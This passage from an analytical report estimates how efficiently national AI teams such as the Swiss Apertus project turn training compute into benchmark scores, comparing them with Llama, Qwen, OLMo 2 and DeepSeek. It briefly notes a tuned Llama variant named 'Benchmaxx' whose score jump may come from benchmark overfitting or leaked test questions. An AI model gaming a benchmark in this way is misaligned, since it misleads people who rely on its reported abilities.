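| EuroLLM-1.7B (EU) | 1.7 billion (reported) | 4 trillion (reported) | 0.017 (reported by the Apertus researchers, apparently at half the usual count) | 0.041 (derived) |
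| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | unknown | unknown | 21 (outside estimate) | unknown |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | unknown | unknown | 150 (outside estimate) | unknown |

For the Swiss, Korean and European models, the two compute columns agree to within about 30 per cent once the halved figures are doubled. Readers can estimate a model's training compute from the first two columns, parameters and tokens, even when the team doesn't publish a total.

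In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 open releases from 17 model families against 24 criteria. Only two releases fully met the criterion for disclosing the compute used in final training. Others gave GPU-hours or a budget without enough detail about the method or the stage of training. But 37 of the 41 stated the size of their training data, which is enough to estimate training compute when combined with the parameter count.

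Disclosure can get worse over time. Islam and Zaman gave the first Falcon models, from Abu Dhabi, 10 points out of 24 for documentation, tied for the highest score among models released with their weights but without their full data and code. Later Falcon releases scored 4, 7 and 6. Across all the model families they followed, documentation got worse in 11 cases and better in six. An analyst tracking whether a national team is becoming more efficient may therefore find its later models harder to measure than its first.

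### What the leading companies disclose

The companies that national teams most want to compare themselves with publish the least. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most compute-intensive models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they reveal, found that training compute was one of the subjects they disclosed least about.

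*Misinformation by Omission* (2025) tracked disclosure across 754 notable models in Epoch AI's database. By early 2025, the developers of most new models published neither the training compute nor the weights. Such models accounted for 84 per cent of language-model use, measured in tokens.

Outside estimates have filled part of the gap, but they are becoming scarcer too. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 models released up to August 2026, using compute figures mainly from Epoch AI. All 35 open-weight models had an estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed models had none, including every closed model from 2026. The sample included the models Costa considered most important for forecasting but was not a complete list of releases.

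Compute estimates for closed models often depend on indirect clues. Epoch AI published the reasoning behind its figures for a group of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Its estimate for GPT-4 comes from second-hand reports about the chips and the training time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it started from comments by Anthropic suggesting that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and concluded that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For Claude Opus 4, it worked from an uncertain estimate for an earlier, smaller model. It gave no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

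Epoch AI gives each record a confidence label that stands for a 90 per cent interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. These bands are generic and can be too wide for a particular model. For example, Epoch AI labels its estimate for Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as "Speculative". That label implies a range from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, though the upper end would have needed far more chips than xAI owned. At the lower end, Grok 4 would have used only three times as much compute as Qwen3, rather than the hundred times that the central estimates suggest.

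### Estimates that assume the answer

Some of Epoch AI's estimates can't be used to measure efficiency because they are derived from benchmark scores. Epoch AI fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches a closed model's score. When it tested this method by treating known models as unknown, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.0.

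That is accurate enough for some purposes, such as guessing which models exceed a legal threshold. But the method assumes that the closed model is about as efficient as the models used to draw the curve, so dividing the model's score by this compute estimate will make it look ordinarily efficient, whatever its true efficiency. DeepSeek-V2, one of the test cases, used 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the method estimated 4.6 × 10²⁴ because the model was unusually good for its compute. If DeepSeek had kept its figures secret, the data would not have shown that efficiency. Epoch AI itself says that analyses of benchmarks and compute should exclude these estimates, and its database records the method behind each figure so that users can remove them.

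### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record their training compute, but does not require them to publish it. Under Annex XI, they must document the training time and the computational resources used in training, such as the number of operations. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. A separate rule requires a public summary of the training content, which covers data but not compute.

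Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training compute is above 10²⁵ FLOP, and developers must notify the European Commission if a model exceeds that threshold. Apertus 70B, at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below it. European regulators may therefore be able to obtain exact figures for the leading closed models that outside researchers still have to guess.

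### An uneven comparison

When an analyst compares a national model with a leading closed one, nearly all the uncertainty about compute comes from the closed model. Training Apertus 70B took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take perhaps 10 per cent. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranges from 1.6 to 15 times as much. That ninefold range is too wide for the analyst to detect most differences in skill, such as DeepSeek's estimated advantage over small developers, which was only a factor of 2.3.

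More careful work on the national side would hardly narrow this range. The practical alternative is to compare national models with open-weight ones, whose parameter and token counts are usually public. This gives much better figures, but it measures efficiency only against open-weight developers. As Costa points out, whether a compute figure exists depends on the developer, the date and whether the model is open, so the models with known compute are not a random sample. A national team that matches Chinese and American open-weight developers could still be far less efficient than OpenAI or Anthropic, and public compute data would not show it.

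## Turning a score gap into a compute ratio

Dividing a model's benchmark score by its compute is a poor measure of efficiency because scores rise roughly with the logarithm of compute. A tenfold increase in compute adds some points but does not multiply the score by ten, so the ratio ranks the smallest models as the most efficient.

MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in subjects from law to physics. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Nvidia's Minitron 4B scored 18 per cent on it with 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP of training compute. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 30 per cent with 7.9 × 10²³, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 85 per cent with an estimated 4 × 10²⁷. In points per FLOP, Minitron looks about 190 times as efficient as Llama 2 and more than 300,000 times as efficient as GPT-4.5. This measure favours low compute so heavily that a model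 with almost no training would beat all three. Dividing by the logarithm of compute has the opposite bias, putting GPT-4.5 first and Minitron last, because the scores vary far more than the logarithms do.

A better measure is how much compute a reference developer would have needed to reach the same score. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, calculated a version of this using scores for 77 base models, which have been pre-trained but not tuned further. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes that one developer built in much the same way. Within a family, general ability rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but some families' lines were higher or steeper than others. Ruan and colleagues chose Llama 2 as the reference and, for every other model, found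 the compute at which the Llama 2 line reaches the same ability. If a model trained with 10²³ FLOP has the ability that the Llama 2 line reaches at 5 × 10²³ FLOP, its compute factor against Llama 2 is 5.

A more recent formula comes from *InfiX-V1* (2026), a technical report on a mixture-of-experts model:

efficiency = (1 − score)^(−1/α) / compute

Here α is a constant fitted to other open models. The formula is meant to reflect that each extra point takes more compute as a model gets closer to a perfect score. On this measure, InfiX-V1 is about eight times as efficient as the next best model in the comparison. The formula works for models with similar scores, but at the bottom of the scale it has the same flaw as simple division. A model that scores zero gets a value of 1 / compute, so the less its developer trains it, the more efficient it looks. The formula also doesn't account for release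 dates.

### From a score to a compute factor

The most useful version for judging developers is the regression in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT. It has the form:

logit(score) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The first step is to correct the score for guessing. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a model that guesses gets about 10 per cent, which the correction turns into zero. The next step is to take the logit of the corrected score s, which is ln(s / (1 − s)). As compute grows, scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top, and the logit straightens this S-shaped curve.

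The slope β is 0.789, so ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the logit. That would raise a model's score from 30 to 49 per cent, from 50 to 69 or from 90 to 95. The period effect captures progress that all developers shared. The developer effect captures how far one developer's models sit above or below the curve on average. The residual is the part of each model's result that the other terms don't explain.

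A developer effect raises the logit by as much as some amount of extra compute would. To find that amount, divide the effect by the slope, which gives the answer in powers of ten:

compute factor = 10^(developer effect / β)

DeepSeek's effect is 0.282. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.357, and 10^0.357 is 2.3. Microsoft's effect is 1.407, which gives 10^1.783, or about 60. The baseline is a group of small developers, so a small developer would need 2.3 times DeepSeek's compute to match DeepSeek's score, and about 60 times Microsoft's compute to match Microsoft's.

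The coefficients also give predicted scores. With 10²⁴ FLOP in the study's last period (July 2024 to March 2025), a typical small developer would score about 19 per cent, DeepSeek 23 and Microsoft 48.

The table gives the effects for the study's ten main developers. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors, with the slope held at 0.789.

| Developer | Effect (standard error) | Compute factor | Approximate 95 per cent range |
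|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 (0.070) | 61 | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | 60 | 37 to 99 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 (0.159) | 23 | 9 to 57 |
| xAI | 0.890 (0.745) | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 (0.198) | 7 | 2 to 22 |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 5 | 1 to 23 |
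| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

The ranges for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too wide to show whether these companies are more efficient than small developers. The main reason is probably uncertainty in the slope. Their models used thousands of times as much compute as a typical small developer's, so a slight error in the slope causes a large error in the predicted score.

The ranges for Nvidia and Microsoft are probably too narrow. Mertens and colleagues grouped models by developer to calculate standard errors. This method misses chance variation in a single developer's results, because the developer effect absorbs the average of those results.

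### What the 809 models show

The study covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the model-sharing company Hugging Face tested open-weight models under one procedure. The researchers added 87 models from TIGER Lab, which created MMLU-Pro. Developers had reported some of those scores themselves. The researchers collected token counts by hand and calculated compute with the parameter rule. For 16 models, including large closed ones, they used estimates from LifeArchitect.ai. They left out ten reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on how much compute these models use while answering.

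A Shapley decomposition estimates each factor's contribution to the differences in scores by adding the factors to the regression in every possible order and averaging how much each one improves the fit. Training compute accounted for 32 per cent of the variation, developer effects for 14 per cent and shared progress for about 7 per cent. The remaining 47 per cent was specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from the ten main developers, compute accounted for 45 per cent and the unexplained part fell to 36 per cent.

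Of the 809 models, 770 came from the leaderboard, and those consist of only 211 base models and tuned versions of them. Each tuned version was assigned the token count of its base model. The small developers in the baseline therefore probably include many who adapted another company's model, so a compute factor of 2.3 doesn't mean 2.3 times the efficiency of a small team training from scratch.

Shared progress was worth a factor of 7.5 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last. The midpoints of these periods are about 20 months apart, so the yearly rate is roughly 3.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a similar rate, 3.2, for the cost of running models after allowing for cheaper hardware. The sample probably can't separate the last period from the middle one, which ran from October 2023 to June 2024. Their effects are 0.692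 and 0.702, which taken literally would mean that shared progress stopped in mid-2024. An analyst comparing models a few months apart therefore shouldn't rely on these effects for the date correction.

At the frontier, most of the improvement came from compute. The logit rose by 2.5 from Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Additional compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and developer effects 0.3. The model-specific part subtracted 1.3, largely because GPT-4.5 did poorly for its estimated compute. By this accounting, compute explains 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's, which Mertens and colleagues summarise as 80 to 90 per cent. They conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without better access to compute.

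That result depends on an uncertain figure for GPT-4.5's compute. LifeArchitect estimates 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for the later Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the LifeArchitect estimate, the contribution of compute would fall by about 0.8 and the model would no longer look so inefficient.

Efficiency mattered more below the frontier. Among the main developers, the compute needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to this fall. With small developers included, the fall was about 8,000-fold.

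Minitron is a doubtful example of efficiency, however. Nvidia made it by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the smaller version on the original's outputs, using about 94 billion tokens. By the parameter rule, this retraining alone took about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, close to the study's figure for all of Minitron's training. The study therefore seems to leave out the compute Nvidia had already used on the larger model.

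Models from the same developer also differed widely. After accounting for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. When the researchers repeated the analysis for 785 models using MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics questions, that ratio was 186 and shared progress accounted for an 11-fold gain in efficiency.

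Later tuning may explain why mathematics varies so much more. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the score that only the top 2 per cent of tuned models exceed at each level of compute. Base models came close to that score on MMLU-Pro but fell far below it on MATH Level 5, so the MATH score depends heavily on what a developer does after pre-training. MMLU-Pro is therefore the better benchmark for judging how well a team handled pre-training.

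### How the slope changes the answer

The slope converts logits into compute, so a compute factor is only as reliable as the slope. When Mertens and colleagues split the main developers' models at the median compute, the slope was 1.096 for the models that used less compute and 0.467 for those that used more. The table shows how much compute a gap of 0.5 logits, such as that between scores of 50 and 62 per cent, represents at each slope.

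| Models used to estimate the slope | Slope | Compute ratio for a gap of 0.5 logits |
|---|---|---|
| Main developers, smaller half | 1.096 | 2.9 |
| Main developers, all sizes | 0.885 | 3.7 |
| All 809 models | 0.789 | 4.3 |
| Main developers, larger half | 0.467 | 11.8 |

The same score gap could thus mean that one team is three times or twelve times as efficient as another. The compute ratio is even more sensitive to the slope when the gap is large, because the slope is in the exponent. A gap of 1 logit means a ratio of 8 at the steepest slope and 139 at the flattest.

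The slope for large models may be flat partly because extra compute raises scores on this test less at that scale. But errors in the compute figures for many models would also flatten it, by making the link between compute and score look weaker than it is. Compute estimates are least reliable for the largest closed models. A slope that is too flat exaggerates every compute factor calculated from it.

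The researchers checked whether the slope changed over time. It was 0.642 in the first period and 0.128 and 0.160 higher in the later two, but neither increase was statistically significant. They also tried other ways of handling release dates and other S-shaped curves, and got similar results. None of these checks removes the difference between small and large models, so a compute factor for a national model should come with the slope used and the result at the alternative slopes.

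### Whether DeepSeek's low factor is credible

DeepSeek comes last among the ten main developers, which is surprising for a company known for training strong models with little compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, which R1 nearly matched on some benchmarks. The 809-model study excludes reasoning models but includes DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on.

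The low ranking is at least partly due to how the study counted compute. It lists V3, a mixture-of-experts model, at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, gives the training data as 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by the total parameters and the tokens reproduces the study's figure. The rule requires active parameters, which give 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 18 times less.

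The chip-hours confirm the lower figure. The survey puts V3's training at 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chip. If training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, each chip averaged about 330 teraFLOP per second, an ordinary speed. If it took 6.0 × 10²⁵, each chip would have averaged about 5,900, roughly three times its peak speed even for 8-bit arithmetic.

The more of DeepSeek's models have the same error, the more the correction would raise its factor. If V3 were one of four DeepSeek models and the only one affected, the factor would rise from 2.3 to about 4.7. It would rise to about 10 if half the models were affected, and to 41 if all of them were. A new regression would also change the slope, since other developers' mixture-of-experts models may have the same error.

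The error also weakens a check on the frontier result. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates, which made V3 the best model of the last period. The logit rose by about 1.8 between Llama 2 70B and V3, and they attributed 1.5 of this to compute. But when compute is calculated from active parameters, V3 used only about four times as much as Llama 2 70B. At a slope of 0.789, that accounts for about 0.5 of the rise, less than a third.

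Even without the correction, DeepSeek's position depends on which models are compared. Microsoft's 26-fold advantage over DeepSeek in the full sample shrinks to 1.3-fold among the larger half of the main developers' models. In that half, DeepSeek is ahead of 01.AI, Qwen and Meta, all of which are ahead of it in the full sample. It is about six times as efficient as Qwen and seven times as efficient as Meta.

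The high factors at the top of the table are also questionable. Nvidia's factor benefits from models like Minitron, which was pruned and distilled from a larger model. Microsoft's small Phi models were trained heavily on synthetic text, and the study lists good datasets and teacher models among the possible ingredients of a "secret sauce". A factor of 60 may therefore partly reflect compute used to train and run other models.

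DeepSeek's figure of 2.3 is not a credible measure of its engineers' skill. Counting all of A.X K1's parameters would distort that model's result almost as badly.

### What one team's record can show

Most national teams have trained only one or two large models, so it matters how much we can infer about a developer from a single model. We can estimate this roughly from the 41-fold spread between the 10th and 90th percentiles, which is 1.61 orders of magnitude. In a normal distribution, these percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation is about 1.61 / 2.56 = 0.63 orders of magnitude.

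The 95 per cent range for one model is 1.96 standard deviations either way, which is 1.23 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 17. A team whose only model is ten times less efficient than its contemporaries could therefore still be an average team that had a bad result. Averaging over several models divides the range, in orders of magnitude, by the square root of their number.

| Models from the team | 95 per cent range, either way |
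|---|---|
| 1 | 17 times |
| 2 | 7.5 times |
| 4 | 4.1 times |
| 10 | 2.5 times |

An analyst would need about 12 models from the same team to distinguish a factor of 2.3 from no difference. Comparing two teams is harder because both results vary. With one model from each team, the gap would have to be about 55-fold to fall outside the range. On MATH Level 5, the 186-fold spread gives a single model a range of a factor of 54 in either direction.

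Such differences can arise even between two recent models from the same company. *InfiX-V1* tested the base versions of DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4-Flash under the same conditions. On MMLU-Pro, V4-Pro scored 67.9 per cent with 47.9 billion active parameters, and V4-Flash scored 66.0 per cent with 12.7 billion. If DeepSeek trained both on the same number of tokens, V4-Pro took 3.8 times as much compute. At a slope of 0.789, its higher score corresponds to only 1.3 times as much compute, so V4-Flash would be nearly three times as efficient.

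The ranges in the table may be too wide for a national team's main general-purpose model, because the 41-fold spread includes errors in the compute figures and specialised models, such as those tuned for code. In an extreme case, Zhang and colleagues describe a tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, that scored 83 per cent on a reasoning benchmark where the next best version scored 36. They did not establish the cause, but suggest that such isolated jumps can come from overfitting to a benchmark or from leaked test questions.

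For teams with several models, however, the ranges may be too narrow, because the calculation treats a team's models as independent, while a team usually reuses its data and code. If this reuse made the results of any two models from one team correlate at 0.3, the range for ten models would be a factor of 5.6 instead of 2.5.

*Sloth* (2024), which presents a method for predicting benchmark scores, proposes that one model is enough to estimate how efficiently its family turns compute into skills. This is compatible with a 41-fold spread. Ruan and colleagues found that models in one family lie close to a single line, so one model can reveal a good deal about the family's recipe. But the developer's next recipe may be better or worse, so a claim about the team's skill has to cover more than one recipe.

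An analyst can also estimate how much of a model's shortfall is due to its developer. The factors of the ten main developers have a standard deviation of about 0.46 orders of magnitude. If national teams vary about as much, the best guess is that the team accounts for roughly 35 per cent of a single model's gap on the logarithmic scale. For a team with one model ten times less efficient than average, the analyst would then estimate that the team itself is about 2.2 times less efficient. With ten such models, the estimate would rise to about seven times.

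### How much the written record explains

Some of the variation between models comes from design choices that developers publish, such as the proportion of code in the training data. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these choices improve predictions based on size and tokens alone. It covered 92 open base models released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. All were trained from scratch, which makes the sample cleaner than one with many tuned versions.

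The researchers trained two predictors for each benchmark. One used only the number of parameters and tokens, while the other could also use details of the model's design and data. Because many developers don't publish their data mixture, the researchers had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and classified them by type. For models whose data mixture they could check, the share of web-like text in these samples had a correlation of 0.92 with the share in the training data.

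Adding the documented design and data features to the parameter and token counts reduced the prediction error on every benchmark, by between 3 and 28 per cent. On MMLU, the older and easier version of MMLU-Pro, guessing the median score gave an average error of 12.3 points. Using the parameter and token counts cut this to 4.0, and adding the design and data features cut it only a little further, to 3.5.

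Data mattered more than architectural choices such as the type of normalisation, which had small effects. Models with more code in their training data did better at programming and worse on several language tasks, and a code share of 15 to 25 per cent seemed to balance the two. Liu and colleagues tested this by training small models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures, and the results largely agreed. Models that tended to generate questions, including Microsoft's Phi, did better on two of the question-answering benchmarks, which suggests that their training data contained more text resembling the tests.

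The study can't show whether the remaining error comes from tacit skill, because its features leave out most details of how the training was run and its findings are correlations. The sample also doesn't cover everything a national team might build. It has no mixture-of-experts models, few models with more than 50 billion parameters, and mostly English ones. The approach is still useful for national models because a team could copy the features from a published recipe. If adding them to the regression removed most of a national team's shortfall, codified methods would be a better explanation than tacit know-how.

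### Adding national developers to the regression

The 809-model study does not estimate a separate effect for any national team, and its data end before the release of Apertus or A.X K1. An analyst could extend it, starting by collecting more test scores. Hugging Face closed its leaderboard in March 2025, but Zhang and colleagues have since run the same tests on about 2,400 other open-weight models released up to March 2026. Running those tests on national models would avoid comparing scores that developers obtained with different prompts or settings.

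The analyst would need to correct the compute figures for every mixture-of-experts model, not only the national ones. The sample should also include each model trained from scratch only once and exclude tuned versions. Otherwise the analysis would partly compare a national team with people who spent a few hours adapting a Llama model. The analyst would then need to estimate new period effects for 2025 and 2026, using enough models from other developers that no single national release determines those effects.

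If a team that has released only one model had its own developer effect, that effect would absorb the whole gap, including the part due to luck, and leave a residual of zero. It would be better to treat developer effects as draws from a common distribution. This pulls estimates based on few models towards the average, as in the calculation for a model ten times less efficient than its peers.

Abu Dhabi's Falcon would be a good first case because it comes in several sizes and generations. The models Ruan and colleagues collected already include four Falcon models, with 1 to 180 billion parameters. If their results were independent, four models would narrow the range to a factor of about four either way.

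The regression could estimate the efficiency of national teams as a group more precisely than that of a single model. Suppose 20 teams contributed one model each, and they differed in efficiency about as much as the ten main developers do. The 95 per cent range for their average compute factor would be a factor of about 2.2 either way, compared with a factor of 17 for any one model. That would be precise enough to detect a typical threefold shortfall, but not to identify which teams were responsible.

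The choice of baseline also needs care, because the small developers in the original study set a low standard. At 10²⁴ FLOP, Zhang and colleagues put the threshold for the top 2 per cent on MMLU-Pro at 56.3 per cent, or about 51 per cent after correcting for guessing. The regression predicts 19 per cent for a small developer in the last period it covers. With a slope of 0.789, that gap is equivalent to a nearly 90-fold difference in compute. A national team could therefore be 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers and still need almost 40 times as much compute to match the best results at 10²⁴ FLOP.

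## A Swiss run with its books open

Apertus 70B is the easiest national model to assess with this measure. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, along with Apertus 8B, the scripts for rebuilding the training data, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Hernández-Cano and colleagues also gave both models and their main competitors the same tests, and described what went wrong during training.

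### Models of similar size

The closest match is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, from July 2024. Meta says it trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, the same number as the Swiss team, so the parameter rule gives both models 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Alibaba used 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 72B. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is closest to Apertus in approach because the institute also publishes its data and code. The institute used about 6 trillion tokens for the 32-billion-parameter version and 4 trillion for the 7-billion one.

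In the table, compute comes from the parameter rule and scores are percentages. "Everyday reasoning" is the average of six commonsense and language tests. MMLU tests knowledge in English, Global-MMLU is a multilingual version, and INCLUDE tests regional knowledge in 44 languages. The last column shows the average score of the chat-tuned versions on six tests.

| Model | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Everyday reasoning | MMLU | Global-MMLU | INCLUDE | Code and mathematics, after tuning |
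|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 | 67.5 | 65.2 | 58.2 | 57.0 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 | 67.3 | 75.9 | 69.8 | 64.1 | 74.3 (Llama 3.3) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 | 69.8 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.7 | 74.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 1.2 | 67.7 | 71.9 | 57.4 | 50.6 | 56.7 |
| Apertus 8B | 0.72 | 65.8 | 61.6 | 55.3 | 54.8 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 65.4 | 63.4 | 52.1 | 48.8 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | 64.4 | 71.9 | 60.3 | 53.9 | – |
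| OLMo 2 7B | 0.17 | 64.0 | 60.5 | 41.1 | 33.8 | 45.8 |

On everyday reasoning, Apertus 70B is level with Llama 70B, but all the models' scores in this column are close. Qwen2.5 72B took 46 times as much compute as OLMo 2 7B and scored less than six points higher. Llama 70B's average also looks too low. It scored 56.5 per cent on HellaSwag, one of the six tests, while Llama 8B scored 60.0, which suggests a problem with the test run. If Llama 70B had matched OLMo 2 32B on that test, its average would have been 69.0.

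The gap with Llama is widest in the code and mathematics column, but it is weak evidence about pre-training. Most of the competing models had reinforcement learning after pre-training, which is known to improve these skills, and the Swiss team had not yet applied it to Apertus. The team also published no code or mathematics scores for the base models, so the knowledge tests are the best basis for a compute factor.

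### How large the shortfall is

MMLU questions have four options, so the correction for guessing counts a score of 25 per cent as zero. On the logit scale, the corrected scores are 0.14 for Apertus 70B and 0.75 for Llama 3.1 70B, a gap of 0.60.

The slope of 0.789 from the 809-model study applies to MMLU-Pro, a harder test than MMLU. Three of the developers in the table each trained a small and a large model by much the same recipe, so their scores give a slope for MMLU itself. Ten times as much compute adds 0.74 to the logit for Llama and OLMo 2, and 0.75 for Qwen2.5. With a slope of 0.74, the gap of 0.60 corresponds to a compute ratio of 6.5, so Meta could have matched Apertus 70B's score with a model of about 11 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens.

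The next table gives the other comparisons, adjusted for differences in compute. The ranges use the steepest and flattest slopes in the 809-model study, 1.096 and 0.467.

| Comparison on MMLU | How many times less efficient Apertus was | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B and Llama 3.1 70B | 6.5 | 3.5 to 20 |
| Apertus 70B and Qwen2.5 72B | 25 | 8 to 190 |
| Apertus 70B and OLMo 2 32B | 17 | 12 to 34 |
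| Apertus 8B and Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Apertus 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | 5 | 3 to 14 |
| Apertus 8B and OLMo 2 7B | 3.6 | 3.2 to 3.8 |

These figures are not adjusted for release date. Apertus came out 14 months after Llama 3.1. If the compute needed for a fixed score falls to a third each year, Apertus's shortfall against a developer of Llama's standard releasing a model in September 2025 would be about 23-fold. OLMo 2 32B came out only six months before Apertus, so that comparison depends much less on the assumed rate.

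They also do not allow for language. The Swiss team gave about 40 per cent of its data to languages other than English, which should lower the model's scores on English tests and raise them on multilingual ones. Apertus 70B leads every model in the evaluation on XCOPA, a test of commonsense reasoning in several languages, but it trails Llama 70B by 11.6 points on Global-MMLU, slightly more than the 10.7 on the English version. Scores on Global-MMLU rise faster with compute, with a slope of about 1.0 for Llama, so the gap there corresponds to a factor of only about 4 in compute.

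### The shortfall grows with the model

At 8 billion parameters, Apertus is about as compute-efficient as Llama on MMLU and about 1.5 times as efficient on Global-MMLU. At 70 billion, it is several times less efficient than Llama on both. Apertus 70B also scored below Apertus 8B on ARC, a set of school science questions, and on a test of knowledge about Switzerland. Hernández-Cano and colleagues noticed that their two models' scores were closer than is usual within a model family.

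Ten times as much compute raised the MMLU logit by only 0.20 for Apertus, compared with 0.74 or 0.75 for the other three families. If Apertus had followed their slope, the 70B model would have scored about 74 per cent instead of 65. That nine-point gap is equivalent to nearly a fivefold difference in compute, which is most of the 6.5-fold shortfall against Llama.

Many of the usual explanations apply to both Apertus models, which had the same data sources, mix of languages, legal filters and tokeniser. These may explain why Apertus 8B is 3.6 times less efficient than OLMo 2 7B, but they do not readily explain why the disadvantage grows with size. Poor data could in principle hold back a larger model more, since a larger model can learn more from good data. But OLMo 2 also relies on open data, and it improved with size at the normal rate.

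### A learning rate that may have been too low

The team mainly suspects the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move after each batch of text. Too high a rate makes training unstable, while too low a rate wastes compute without any visible fault because the model learns less from each batch.

Developers usually keep the learning rate high for most of a run and lower it at the end, which tends to improve the model markedly. The Swiss team lowered it over the last 1.5 trillion tokens and switched to its best data when the decrease began. Apertus 8B improved as expected, but Apertus 70B showed no clear change in how fast its error fell and no large jump in its benchmark scores. Hernández-Cano and colleagues think the peak rate was probably too low, so the model had not yet finished learning from the previous data mix.

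The published settings fit this explanation. The peak learning rate fell elevenfold, from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ for the 8B model to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ for the 70B model. Meta only halved its rate between the same two sizes of Llama 3, from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The Swiss team could not simply copy Meta's numbers because it used a different optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes. The team's optimiser, AdEMAMix, gives older batches more weight than the standard one does, and nobody had used it on a language model this large.

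The explanation is still a guess, because the team did not rerun the model with a higher learning rate. The larger model also had larger batches, and other settings may have suited it less well. The team knew which experiments were missing, but wrote that its tight schedule left no time to work out how the learning rate should change with model size or to try more values at full scale.

Training was "extremely stable", more so than the team had expected, which may have been a warning sign. The prediction error never spiked badly, and the only serious numerical failure, which the team blamed on hardware, went away after a restart from an earlier checkpoint. Someone who had trained several models of this size might have taken such a smooth run as a hint that the learning rate could go higher. Tacit know-how would involve this kind of judgement, although there is no record of whether anyone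 on the team raised the question.

### What the small experiments showed

The Swiss team's tests before the main run suggest the group is competent. These tests, called ablations, change one part of the recipe at a time. The researchers started from a tuned, Llama-style model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained each variant on 100 billion tokens. The baseline finished with a loss, or prediction error, of 2.037. Replacing the optimiser with AdEMAMix lowered it to 2.002, and a new activation function (a simple calculation inside each layer) called xIELU lowered it to 1.997. Other changes, such as preventing the model from looking from one document into the next, made almost no difference.

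They then put all the successful changes into a 3-billion-parameter model. It reached the baseline's final loss with 30 to 40 per cent fewer tokens, which is a compute factor of 1.4 to 1.7.

A second test compared the team's design with the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. The team trained its design on the same text used for OLMo 2's first 20,000 steps, matching the settings where possible. The 1-billion-parameter version needed 46 per cent fewer tokens to reach OLMo 2's loss, and the 7-billion version needed 30 per cent fewer. Better text cannot explain the gain, because the data were identical.

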